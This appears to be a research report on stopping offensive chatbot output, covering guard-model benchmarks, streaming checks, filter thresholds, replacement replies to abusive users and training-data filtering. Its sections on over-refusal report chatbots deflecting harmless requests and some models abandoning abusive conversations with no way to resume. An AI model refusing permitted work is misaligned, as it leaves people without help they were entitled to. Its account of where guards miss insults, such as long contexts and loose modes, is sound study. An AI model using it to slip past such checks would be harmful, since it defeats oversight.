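| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, 17 languages | Toxic text, English |
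| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 68.9 | 53.4 | 37.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 65.6 | 50.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict mode in English) | 8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 92.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 80.9 | 80.0* | no score |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (Nvidia) | 4 | 80.2 | 75.3* | no score |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 82.5 | 78.3* | no score |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (separate multilingual version) | 0.8 | 83.6 | 83.1 | no score |

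*From a slightly different version of the test.

For offensive output, the last column matters most. The tests of harmful replies include some hate and insults, but they also cover instructions for violence, crime and self-harm, so a guard can score well on them and still let rudeness through. HaloGuard 2.0 has the best scores for harmful replies, but its policy counts a rude reply as safe if it does not help anyone do harm. It would therefore be the wrong tool for stopping a toy from insulting children.

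Qwen3Guard does much better on toxic text, but only in strict mode. In loose mode its score falls from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, apparently because it labels a lot of toxic text "controversial". A developer who picks loose mode to reduce interruptions would also lose much of the protection against insults. Even strict mode does not reliably catch hate expressed politely, since Qwen3Guard missed most of it in Arabic and Hindi in the HateCheck results described earlier.

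Filters also perform much worse in some languages than their average scores suggest. The multilingual HaloGuard misses 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Its F1 score is 87.1 in English but 64.2 in Hindi, its weakest language, and 73.9 in Thai, the next weakest.

Differences of a point or two between the leading guards mean very little. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an earlier version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. Their guard's lead over Qwen3Guard would probably shrink on new material, because they used its failures on these same tests to design new training examples and chose its thresholds on the tests. However, they removed the test items from the training data, and choosing the thresholds on separate halves of the tests lowered the English score only to 83.3.

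### Long conversations

Offence can depend on earlier turns, but only some guards work well when given the entire conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared guards on human-written conversations using AUROC, the ranking measure Sabadin and colleagues also used (0.5 is chance). Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

Guards also miss more unsafe passages when the text is long. Most work on guards, including *SentGuard* (2026), concerns a single reply, but a child may talk to a toy for an hour. *LongGuard* (2026) hid unsafe passages in harmless text of different lengths and found that recall dropped by over 50% on average across 15 guards. When the harmless text was ordinary conversation, six guards caught an average of 68.7% of unsafe passages in about 250 tokens of text, 44.0% in 2,000 tokens and 27.3% in 32,000.

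The cause was the unsafe passage's small share of the text, not the text's total length. One remedy is to give the guard only the latest reply and a few turns before it, but it then misses any insult that refers back to something much earlier. *LongGuard* also describes a way to adjust how the guard uses attention, without retraining, that raised the average F1 on conversations from 47.0 to 71.0.

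### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display or speak a reply while the model is still writing it. If the filter needs the complete reply, the system has to withhold the reply until it is finished or risk that the user sees or hears offensive content before the filter checks it.

A developer could run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the unfinished reply, but this takes a lot of computation. If the guard checks a 320-token reply every 32 tokens, it processes 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 320, for a total of 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the reply. For a reply twice as long, the total is 10.5 times its length.

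Streaming guards avoid reprocessing earlier tokens by keeping their internal state and scoring each new token as it arrives. One high score is often a false alarm, so the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe. HaloGuard 2.0 stops after two consecutive scores of at least 0.70, or after a single score of 0.975 so that it can catch a harmful one-word reply.

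Scoring an unfinished reply reduces accuracy somewhat, by about two points of F1 on average for Qwen3Guard. The model is fairly good at flagging unsafe text as it appears. The Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and in nearly 86% of them the model's first flag fell inside that sentence.

A streaming guard can also learn to score the user's message and largely ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, and flagged both or neither in the rest. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. The guard had learned to rely on the user's message because nearly 98% of the harmful replies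 in its training data were harmful from the first token. In a chatbot, a guard like this would cut off a calm answer to a rude user.

Further training on matched pairs cut false positives by 38% but did not fully solve the timing problem. In an earlier round of this work, a model built the same way as the released one caught only 47.6% of the harm that began mid-reply.

Even when a streaming guard catches an offensive reply, it has already released whatever the model wrote between the start of the offence and the flag. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of text where any leak is unacceptable. *SentGuard* does this with a short buffer, checking one sentence at a time. That seems well suited to a smart speaker or talking toy, because a sentence takes several seconds to say aloud, which leaves time to check the next one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains the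 guard to predict harm from the unfinished reply.

### Delay and computing cost

HaloGuard 2.0's advertised checking time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is the time for one step, 23.7 milliseconds, divided by the 64 conversations that the guard checks simultaneously on one high-end chip. Within each conversation, a token still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds to check, which limits the guard to about 42 tokens a second. The guard checks one token while the chatbot writes the next, so the user notices a delay only if the chatbot writes faster than that. People speak at two or three words a second, so the delay hardly matters for a talking device.

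Running a second model costs money. *PGuard* (2026) points out that a separate guard needs its own memory and computation, and favours guards that use the chatbot's own internal signals. Guards that reason at length are the most expensive. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. To limit the expense, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs attention and sends only that to the slower reasoning model. Sometimes the slower model runs while the user is already reading, which saves time but means the system may intervene too late.

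### Choosing the threshold

Offensive replies are rare in a good chatbot, so most of the replies that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are offensive, and its filter catches 95% of the offensive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter then blocks 950 offensive replies and 9,990 harmless ones, and misses 50 offensive ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 replies it blocks are offensive.

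The same filter would score much higher on a typical test set. If half the replies were offensive, 99% of its blocks would be correct and its F1 would be 97%, compared with 16% on the million ordinary replies. Scores like those in the table above are therefore useful for comparing guards on the same test, but they are a poor guide to how often a guard will interrupt a normal conversation.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives and lets more offensive replies through. The next table extends the example with invented but plausible error rates.

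| Threshold | Offensive replies stopped | Offensive replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

The filter with the highest share of correct blocks misses half the offensive replies, so a company should choose a threshold by comparing how many harmless replies each increase spares with how many more offensive ones it lets through. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 spares 8,991 harmless replies and lets through 150 more offensive ones, or about 60 harmless replies for each offensive one. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.50 spares 999 for each. A company that considers one offensive reply as bad as 200 needless blocks should choose 0.50. For a toy that talks to small children, the company might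 put the figure above 1,000, which would justify 0.30 if the replacement replies are good enough for a child to tolerate having one reply in 20 blocked.

The right threshold also depends on the topic. Xu and colleagues built a second filter for sensitive topics such as politics, religion and drugs, because their safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of messages about such topics. After testing several thresholds on sensitive and ordinary conversations, they chose 0.70 for sexual content and 0.55 for everything else. A chatbot with this filter still changed the subject in 8.0% of its replies during normal conversation. The filter also recognised only 32% of the sexual material in their test, so a threshold can be too strict for most conversations and still miss most of the material on one subject.

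Adding a second, slower filter improves the trade-off more than moving the threshold does. Suppose a second model reviews the 10,940 replies flagged in the original example, confirming 95% of the offensive ones and clearing 95% of the harmless ones. The system now blocks about 900 offensive replies and 500 harmless ones, so 64% of its blocks are correct. The number of offensive replies that get through rises from 50 to about 98, and the slower model has to process only 1.1% of the traffic. Real systems will do somewhat worse, because a harmless reply that one filter flags is more likely than average to be flagged by another.

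## What should the chatbot say when a filter fires?

When a filter blocks a reply, the chatbot can send a replacement or stay silent. The best response depends on whether the user or the model caused the problem. If the user was abusive, a good reply may discourage further abuse. If the model drafted something offensive in answer to a reasonable message, the user still wants an answer.

Suppose a user tells a smart speaker, "My idiot neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" The model drafts a reply that calls the neighbour a moron and suggests asking him to keep the dog indoors. The filter blocks the draft because of the insult. Here are seven possible replacements, including a non sequitur (a reply that changes the subject).

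| Option | What the speaker says | Effect on the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Nothing | Cannot tell whether the speaker heard the question |
| Fixed apology | "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." | May rephrase, without knowing what went wrong |
| Non sequitur | "Shall we talk about something else? How about cheese?" | Has to ask again or give up |
| Polite refusal | "I'd rather not answer that." | May think that questions about dogs are off limits |
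| Empathetic reply | "That sounds exhausting. I'm sorry I can't help." | Gets sympathy but no advice |
| Challenge | "Please don't call your neighbour an idiot." | Hears an objection to the insult but gets no advice |
| Partial answer | "You could ask him to keep the dog indoors at night." | Gets the advice without the insult |

Only the partial answer is much use here. But most experiments on replacement replies concern abusive users, who may not have a real question.

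### Replies to abusive users

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) studied which chatbot replies to sexual harassment people find appropriate. They condensed the abuse in 600,000 customer conversations into 109 typical messages, ranging from "Are you gay?" to explicit demands. They sent these to 17 systems, including Siri and Alexa, and collected 2,441 replies. Then 472 crowdworkers rated the replies from 0 to 1 by how acceptable they would be in a workplace.

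Polite refusals had the highest average rating (0.480), followed by silence (0.445). Telling the user off scored 0.423 and deliberately changing the subject 0.414. Flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) scored lowest. Ratings varied a lot within each type, with standard deviations of about 0.17 to 0.22, so the type of reply predicts its rating only weakly.

The ranking also depended on the user's message and the rater's age. Evasive answers such as "I'm still figuring that out" scored highest after a sexual demand (0.483) but near the bottom after questions about gender or sexuality (0.376). Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second, though the age results come from only 190 raters.

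People who read a transcript may react differently from the person who sent the abuse. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) therefore had 98 participants talk to three voice agents in turn. They assigned each participant one kind of abuse to use: insults, threats or swearing. One agent avoided the subject, one replied with empathy and one retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic agent, and earlier research had linked such feelings to less aggression. But the participants were abusive because the experiment required it. Cercas Curry and Rieser had made the same objection to a 2019 study by two of the same researchers.

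Two experiments measured how real users behaved after a chatbot replied to their offensive messages. Both used chatbots built for the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams' chatbots talk to the public through Amazon's devices. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape et al., 2020) tested eight types of reply. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) tested the same eight types during a three-month period with 13,276 offensive conversations. The table shows how often users said something else offensive in the same conversation.

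| Reply | Paranjape and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polite avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance, with the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoidance, with the name, and a new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Empathy and a new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Challenge and a new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Asking why the user said it | 52.0% | 95.2% |
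| Asking why, with the name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

The most successful reply in both experiments was something like "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter. So, who's your favorite musician?" This may be partly due to the kind of user who received it, because the chatbot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one. Asking abusers to explain themselves worked badly, apparently because it invited them to repeat the abuse.

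Li and colleagues found that offering a new topic without using the user's name halved repeat offences, but Paranjape and colleagues found no clear difference. Li and colleagues counted repeat offences with a deliberately broad word match, and about 17% of its flags were wrong. That may have inflated their figures, but it does not explain why a new topic helped so much. Their result is probably the better guide because it has much narrower margins of error and a plausible explanation. A user who hears only "I'd rather not talk about that" has little else to respond to. Among users who did not offend again, conversations lasted about 13 more turns when the chatbot offered a new topic and about one more when it did not.

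These studies are hard to combine into one ranking because outsiders' approval, the abuser's guilt and the abuser's later behaviour are different outcomes. The same label can also cover very different wordings. According to Xu and colleagues, the hostile agent in Chin and colleagues' work used lines like "Did you forget to take your medication today?", whereas Li and colleagues' challenge was a calm "That is a very suggestive thing to say", followed by a proposal to move on. Competition rules also prevented Li and colleagues from testing jokes or recording users' ages, so their results do not show which replies work with children.

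### The case against deference

Apple's Siri used to answer "you're a bitch" with "I'd blush if I could". That line became the title of a UNESCO report in which West, Kraut and Chew (2019) argued that meek or playful replies from female-voiced assistants reinforce the idea that women should put up with abuse. Microsoft's Cortana, for example, answered a request for sex with "Nope" but a more aggressive demand with the more polite "I don't think I can help you with that". The concern is reasonable, but it is hard to test whether such replies change how people treat real women.

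UNESCO wanted assistants to answer abuse with replies such as "no" or "that is not appropriate", according to The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias*. Companies adopted milder replies. Futurism reported that after UNESCO shared a draft of its report in April 2019, Apple changed Siri's response to an insult to "I don't know how to respond to that." Alexa began answering the same insult with "I'm not sure what outcome you expect." Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, objects that these replies still deflect the abuse and never label it inappropriate.

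The Alexa Prize results suggest that companies could make chatbots firmer with offensive users without seeing many more repeat offences. When the chatbot also offered a new topic, challenging the user led to about as many repeat offences as politely avoiding the subject (47.1% against 46.6% in the larger experiment). Li and colleagues warn that smoothly avoiding the subject could leave users believing that nobody minds offensive behaviour.

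The empathetic reply did slightly better, at 43.2%, although Li and colleagues say they need more data to confirm the difference. It read "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't", followed by an apology for disappointing the user. As a response to sexual harassment, this is very close to the deference UNESCO criticised. A possible gain of three or four percentage points seems a weak reason to use it.

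### Bland apologies and changes of subject

Replacement replies can also make a chatbot dull. Xu and colleagues trained one version of BlenderBot to answer unsafe messages with a fixed apology that also thanked the user for talking, and another to suggest a random topic from a list of 1,087, such as Cheetos or Piccadilly Circus. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of conversations, one with a modified model and one with the original, and chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

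Evaluators chose the apologising model in 40% of comparisons, a statistically significant loss. They chose the subject-changing model in 46%, which was not significantly different from an even split. Xu and colleagues concluded that changing the subject is more engaging than apologising because it can start a new conversation.

Both models had learned their replies in training, so no filter was involved. The subject-changing model also never changed the subject in the conversations that the crowdworkers compared. The 46% therefore shows that the training did little harm to ordinary conversation, but it is almost no evidence of whether people mind when a chatbot changes the subject.

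The systems with real filters are more informative, but their results are inconsistent. With the sensitive-topic filter described earlier, crowdworkers preferred BlenderBot's filtered version in only 37% of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues added a safety filter, the chatbot changed the subject just as often, but the preference rose to 50%, for reasons they could not explain. Frequent changes of subject may well annoy people, but these experiments do not show how much.

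### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining or deflecting a harmless request. Every false positive from an output filter causes it unless the replacement reply still answers the question. Most of the replies that a filter blocks are likely to be harmless, so a company should write its replacements mainly for people who have done nothing wrong and avoid scolding them.

Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a well-known collection by Röttger and colleagues, also includes harmful requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The score depends on what counts as a refusal. A test that counts only phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss a non sequitur, which is no more helpful.

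An abusive user can also have a harmless request. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026, with 48 conversations per model, in English and Chinese. Every conversation began with a harmless task, such as coding or planning, and escalated over five messages to sustained abuse.

After the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation in 50% of cases without offering any way to resume it. The figure was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% for Qwen3 Max and 21% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did so.

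Both Claude models offered further help in all 48 conversations, but Opus 4.8 did some work on the task in only eight of its final replies and Fable 5 in seven. GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 and Grok 4.5 in 44. Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 of its final replies. Gemini never did, and typically just announced that it was leaving.

Three other language models labelled these replies. Their labels matched human judgments fairly well for ending the conversation (an F1 of 0.836) but less well for milder forms of withdrawal (0.644 to 0.675).

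Whether ending the conversation counts as over-refusal is debatable, since many people would also stop helping someone who kept insulting them. On a shared smart speaker, though, the next person to talk may not be the one who was abusive, so a reply that offers a way to resume seems better.

### Answering the safe part

OpenAI began to move away from outright refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then answer it fully or refuse. For GPT-5 it introduced "safe completions", a training method based on the safety of the reply instead. The model can then give general information without dangerous details, or say what it will not provide and suggest an alternative. OpenAI developed this method mainly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, for example in chemistry, so success there would be only indirect evidence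 of how well it works for insults.

*SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a chatbot's own rudeness. The researchers collected 160,000 exchanges from Chinese social media and gave each one to three workers, who marked the words that made a reply unsafe and wrote a safe alternative. The researchers used these alternatives to train a model that rewrites unsafe replies.

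In one of their examples, a user threatens to punch Bill for eating his doughnut. The chatbot calls the user a fool and says the matter is too trivial to fight over. The rewritten reply keeps the advice but calls the user "too impulsive" instead of a fool. A chatbot that used a fixed non sequitur would have proposed talking about cats.

Rewriting can leave some of the offence in. When a user had lost a wallet and the chatbot replied "You are really stupid", the suggested alternative was "You are so careless!" Deleting the offensive words is not reliable either, because a model trained to find them scored only 56.3 F1, compared with 76 for individual human annotators.

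These failures are the main argument for deflection. A company can check a fixed reply in advance, whereas a rewritten one takes longer to produce and may still be offensive. But deflection can ignore a user's distress. In one of Xu and colleagues' training examples, a user who may be joking or may be miserable says "I hate everyone. Acceptable?", and the model learns to answer by suggesting a conversation about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops.

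When the message contains a real question, the system should first try a partial answer, run it through the filter, and use a fixed reply only if the filter blocks it. For a child, the safe part of the answer may just be a suggestion to ask a parent. When the message is only abuse, a brief, polite refusal followed by a new topic has the best experimental support.

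## What does cleaning the training data achieve?

Developers clean the training data so that the model writes fewer offensive drafts for the output filter to catch and the chatbot to replace. The usual method is data filtering, which removes some text and leaves the rest unchanged. Filtering makes models less offensive in ordinary use, but it can make them worse at recognising offence, and it does not reliably stop people from provoking them into offensive output.

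### Five ways to remove text

| What the developer removes | How it works | What it removes by mistake | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A source | Drops a whole website or collection | The harmless text from that source | Abuse from everywhere else |
| Documents with listed words | Drops any document that contains a banned word | Sex education, novels, news reports that quote a slur | Contempt in polite words |
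| Documents with high scores | Drops any document that a classifier scores above a threshold | Harmless text about minorities or in some dialects | Short abusive passages in long documents |
| An author | Drops everything by people who often post abuse | Their harmless posts | Occasional abuse by other people |
| Tokens | Stops the model from learning to produce the flagged words | Harmless words inside flagged passages | Abuse made up of harmless words |

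Removing a source works best when offensive text is concentrated in it, but that source may not be the one a developer expects. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, leaving out one group of sources at a time. Removing the small "social" group hardly changed a combined measure of toxic output. Removing books lowered it by 6.2%, because the books contained the most profanity and sexual content. But books are also well edited and varied, and the model trained without them did 2.7% worse at answering questions. The changes in toxicity are small enough that chance may explain part of them.

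Word lists take little computing power but are imprecise. The original version of C4, the web collection that Welbl and colleagues filtered further, excluded every page containing any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much a word list removes unnecessarily, although its filters targeted text related to biological weapons. In the data for the last phase of training, 9.36% of documents contained at least two listed terms. A classifier confirmed only a little over half of those, or 4.96% of all documents. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model because it processed only the flagged documents.

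A document classifier used alone makes the identity-word and dialect errors described earlier. It can also remove a lot of good writing. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and higher in quality than low-scoring documents.

Removing posts by author suits forums, where each post has a username. Suppose a developer removes all posts by anyone whose posts are more than 10% toxic. If someone wrote 12 toxic posts out of 100, the other 88 are removed too, while nine toxic posts out of 100 would all stay in the data. The method also removes some veiled hostility that a classifier would miss, since people who are openly abusive in some posts are probably abusive in subtler ways in others. It cannot clean a whole pretraining corpus, because most web pages have no reliable author label.

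Token filtering is the most precise method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated documents. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford tested two versions of token filtering. In one, the model reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

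*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) recommends removing whole examples to keep a model from learning harmful responses, and removing individual tokens when the unwanted feature takes up only a small part of an example. By that rule, removing tokens would suit an example with a stray swear word but not a sarcastic exchange.

### What a current developer removes

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes recent practice at one company. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. It has 501 billion parameters, and Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

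For safety, the company removed duplicates, "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. It plans to add filters for individual harms. In describing this step, the company does not say how much text the filters removed or how they affected Beam's replies. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had criticised other leading developers that mentioned filtering harmful text for the same omission.

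After deleting duplicates, Reflection AI had 47 trillion tokens of English web text, which it filtered for quality to leave 6.7 trillion. It found that standard quality filters would have removed 80–88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that it eventually used, so it filtered those subjects separately. It also set a minimum number of words per page for PDF documents, partly to exclude children's material with many pictures and a limited vocabulary. This minimum makes sense for a model meant mainly for coding, but it removes some of the language that a talking toy would need.

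Filtering training data for quality does not replace filtering it for toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality pages from C4, their models answered questions better but produced more toxic text. Removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output.

### The case for removal

The argument for cleaning training data is that models imitate it. Gehman and colleagues tested this by further training GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, with one version trained only on non-toxic documents and another only on toxic ones. Without a prompt, the original model's probability of toxicity (the chance of at least one toxic text in 25) was 0.33. It fell to 0.09 after non-toxic training and rose to 0.93 after toxic training.

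The cleaner model also improved when continuing an opening, but by less. The last two columns below show the estimated chance that any one continuation was toxic, assuming all openings of the same kind carry the same risk.

| Opening | Probability of toxicity, original | Probability of toxicity, cleaner | Chance per continuation, original | Chance per continuation, cleaner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
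| None | 0.33 | 0.09 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Toxic | 0.88 | 0.59 | 8.1% | 3.5% |

On this estimate, the further training cut the risk by more than half in every case, including after toxic openings. But the cleaner model was still more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic opening than the original model was after a harmless one. So the user's last message can matter more than whether the developer cleaned the data. GPT-2 had already learned from its original, unfiltered corpus, so this experiment shows the effect of adding clean text later, not of removing toxic text from the start.

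A small amount of bad data can also do noticeable damage. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless conversations, with and without a few unsafe examples. GPT-4o then scored the models' replies for safety from 1 to 5. The table shows how adding the unsafe examples changed the share of replies with the worst score.

| Source of the unsafe examples and test | Unsafe examples added | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
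| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 97 | 4.7% → 9.3% | 11.3% → 17.3% | 32.0% → 40.7% |
| XSTest | 66 | 62.0% → 74.0% | 52.0% → 68.0% | 62.0% → 86.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 70 | 33.3% → 38.7% | 47.3% → 52.7% | 56.0% → 60.0% |

Unsafe replies increased in all nine comparisons, although the unsafe examples made up less than 1% of the data. In these tests, an unsafe reply is one that helps with a harmful request, such as how to persuade people that the Rwandan genocide never happened, so most of the risk is different from rudeness. The experiment also concerns fine-tuning, where a hundred examples among 10,000 probably matter much more than the same share of a pretraining corpus, whose effects later training can partly override.

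Finding the bad examples is harder than this result might suggest, because fine-tuning data often includes safe refusals of nasty requests, which look a lot like unsafe examples. One method compares the model's internal representation of each training example with those of known unsafe ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.989 out of 1 at ranking the unsafe examples when the other data was ordinary conversation, but 0.585 when the data also contained safe refusals. The score of WildGuard, a guard model, hardly changed (0.827 and 0.817). A filter that mistakes safe refusals for unsafe examples deletes the data that teaches the model to answer safely.

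Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 most suspicious examples and retrained the models. With one detection method, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of worst replies on ToxicChat fell from 40.7% to 22.7%. With another, its share on JailbreakBench rose from 60.0% to 74.0%. The 22.7% figure is suspiciously low, since the model trained without any unsafe examples scored 32.0%. These tests seem too small to show which detection method is best, but they do show that removing flagged examples sometimes fails to help.

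### What removal costs

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with Perspective at five thresholds and trained a new model on each version. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Fine-tuning every model on labelled examples before testing recognition did not correct this weakness. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed.

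A chatbot built on a model that does not recognise a veiled slur may agree with the slur. Such a model would also be a poor starting point for a guard model.

General ability fell too. The next table shows the average change in performance on question-answering tests, compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
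| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7% |

Some of this loss may come from having less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests this in very small models, using a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly harmed performance and clearly reduced social bias. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. The harm to performance in these models therefore came from the smaller corpus, while much of the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text. The experiment measured bias, not offensive replies, but it suggests that developers with plenty of spare text can avoid part of this loss by replacing what they remove. Adding clean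 text might not restore the ability to recognise toxicity, however.

A light filter therefore looks like a better tradeoff than a strict one for question answering. Performance did not fall at a threshold of 0.95, but this filter removes only the 2% of pages with the most blatant abuse and leaves most milder abuse in place.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model's toxic output easier to reduce afterwards, because of how the model represents concepts internally.

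While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. One can picture each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, so the further the point lies in the "toxicity" direction, the more strongly the model represents toxicity. Models learn more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

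E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With three concepts in two dimensions, the most even arrangement gives each an entanglement of 0.5. When N concepts share M dimensions and N is larger than M, at least one concept must have an entanglement of √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more.

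Entanglement matters for activation steering, which shifts a model's activations while it generates text. To reduce toxicity, the developer replaces the activations h with h − αv, where v is the toxicity direction and α is the size of the shift. Suppose the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary. Shifting the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also shifts them 8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model may get worse at discussing illness.

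Li and colleagues first tested whether rare concepts are more entangled. They trained tiny models with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns, some rarer than others. Adding more examples of the rare patterns sharply reduced their entanglement, towards the average of about 0.8 for the rest. By analogy, a model that has seen very little toxic text may have a poorly separated concept of toxicity.

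They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version's training data included the same amount of clean text from C4. The researchers added posts from 4chan in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice.

Li and colleagues used probes to test how well these models represented toxicity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text from the activations of one part of a model. Here, the property was whether people had labelled the text toxic. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. But the toxic model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads are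 the best places to steer.

Steering shifted the activations of 30 attention heads at three strengths. The other methods tested were a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups, and the models had to continue text from it. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

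| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
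| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then began to rise but stayed below the clean model's level. DPO gave its best results at 10% or 15%, depending on the test, and both scores were worse at 20%. Li and colleagues call 10% the best amount for their small setup and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

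The DPO result is the most relevant to commercial chatbots, since many developers train on preferences in some form. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text was less than half as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the model trained without it, with only slightly higher loss. The toxic text helped very little with supervised fine-tuning.

### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

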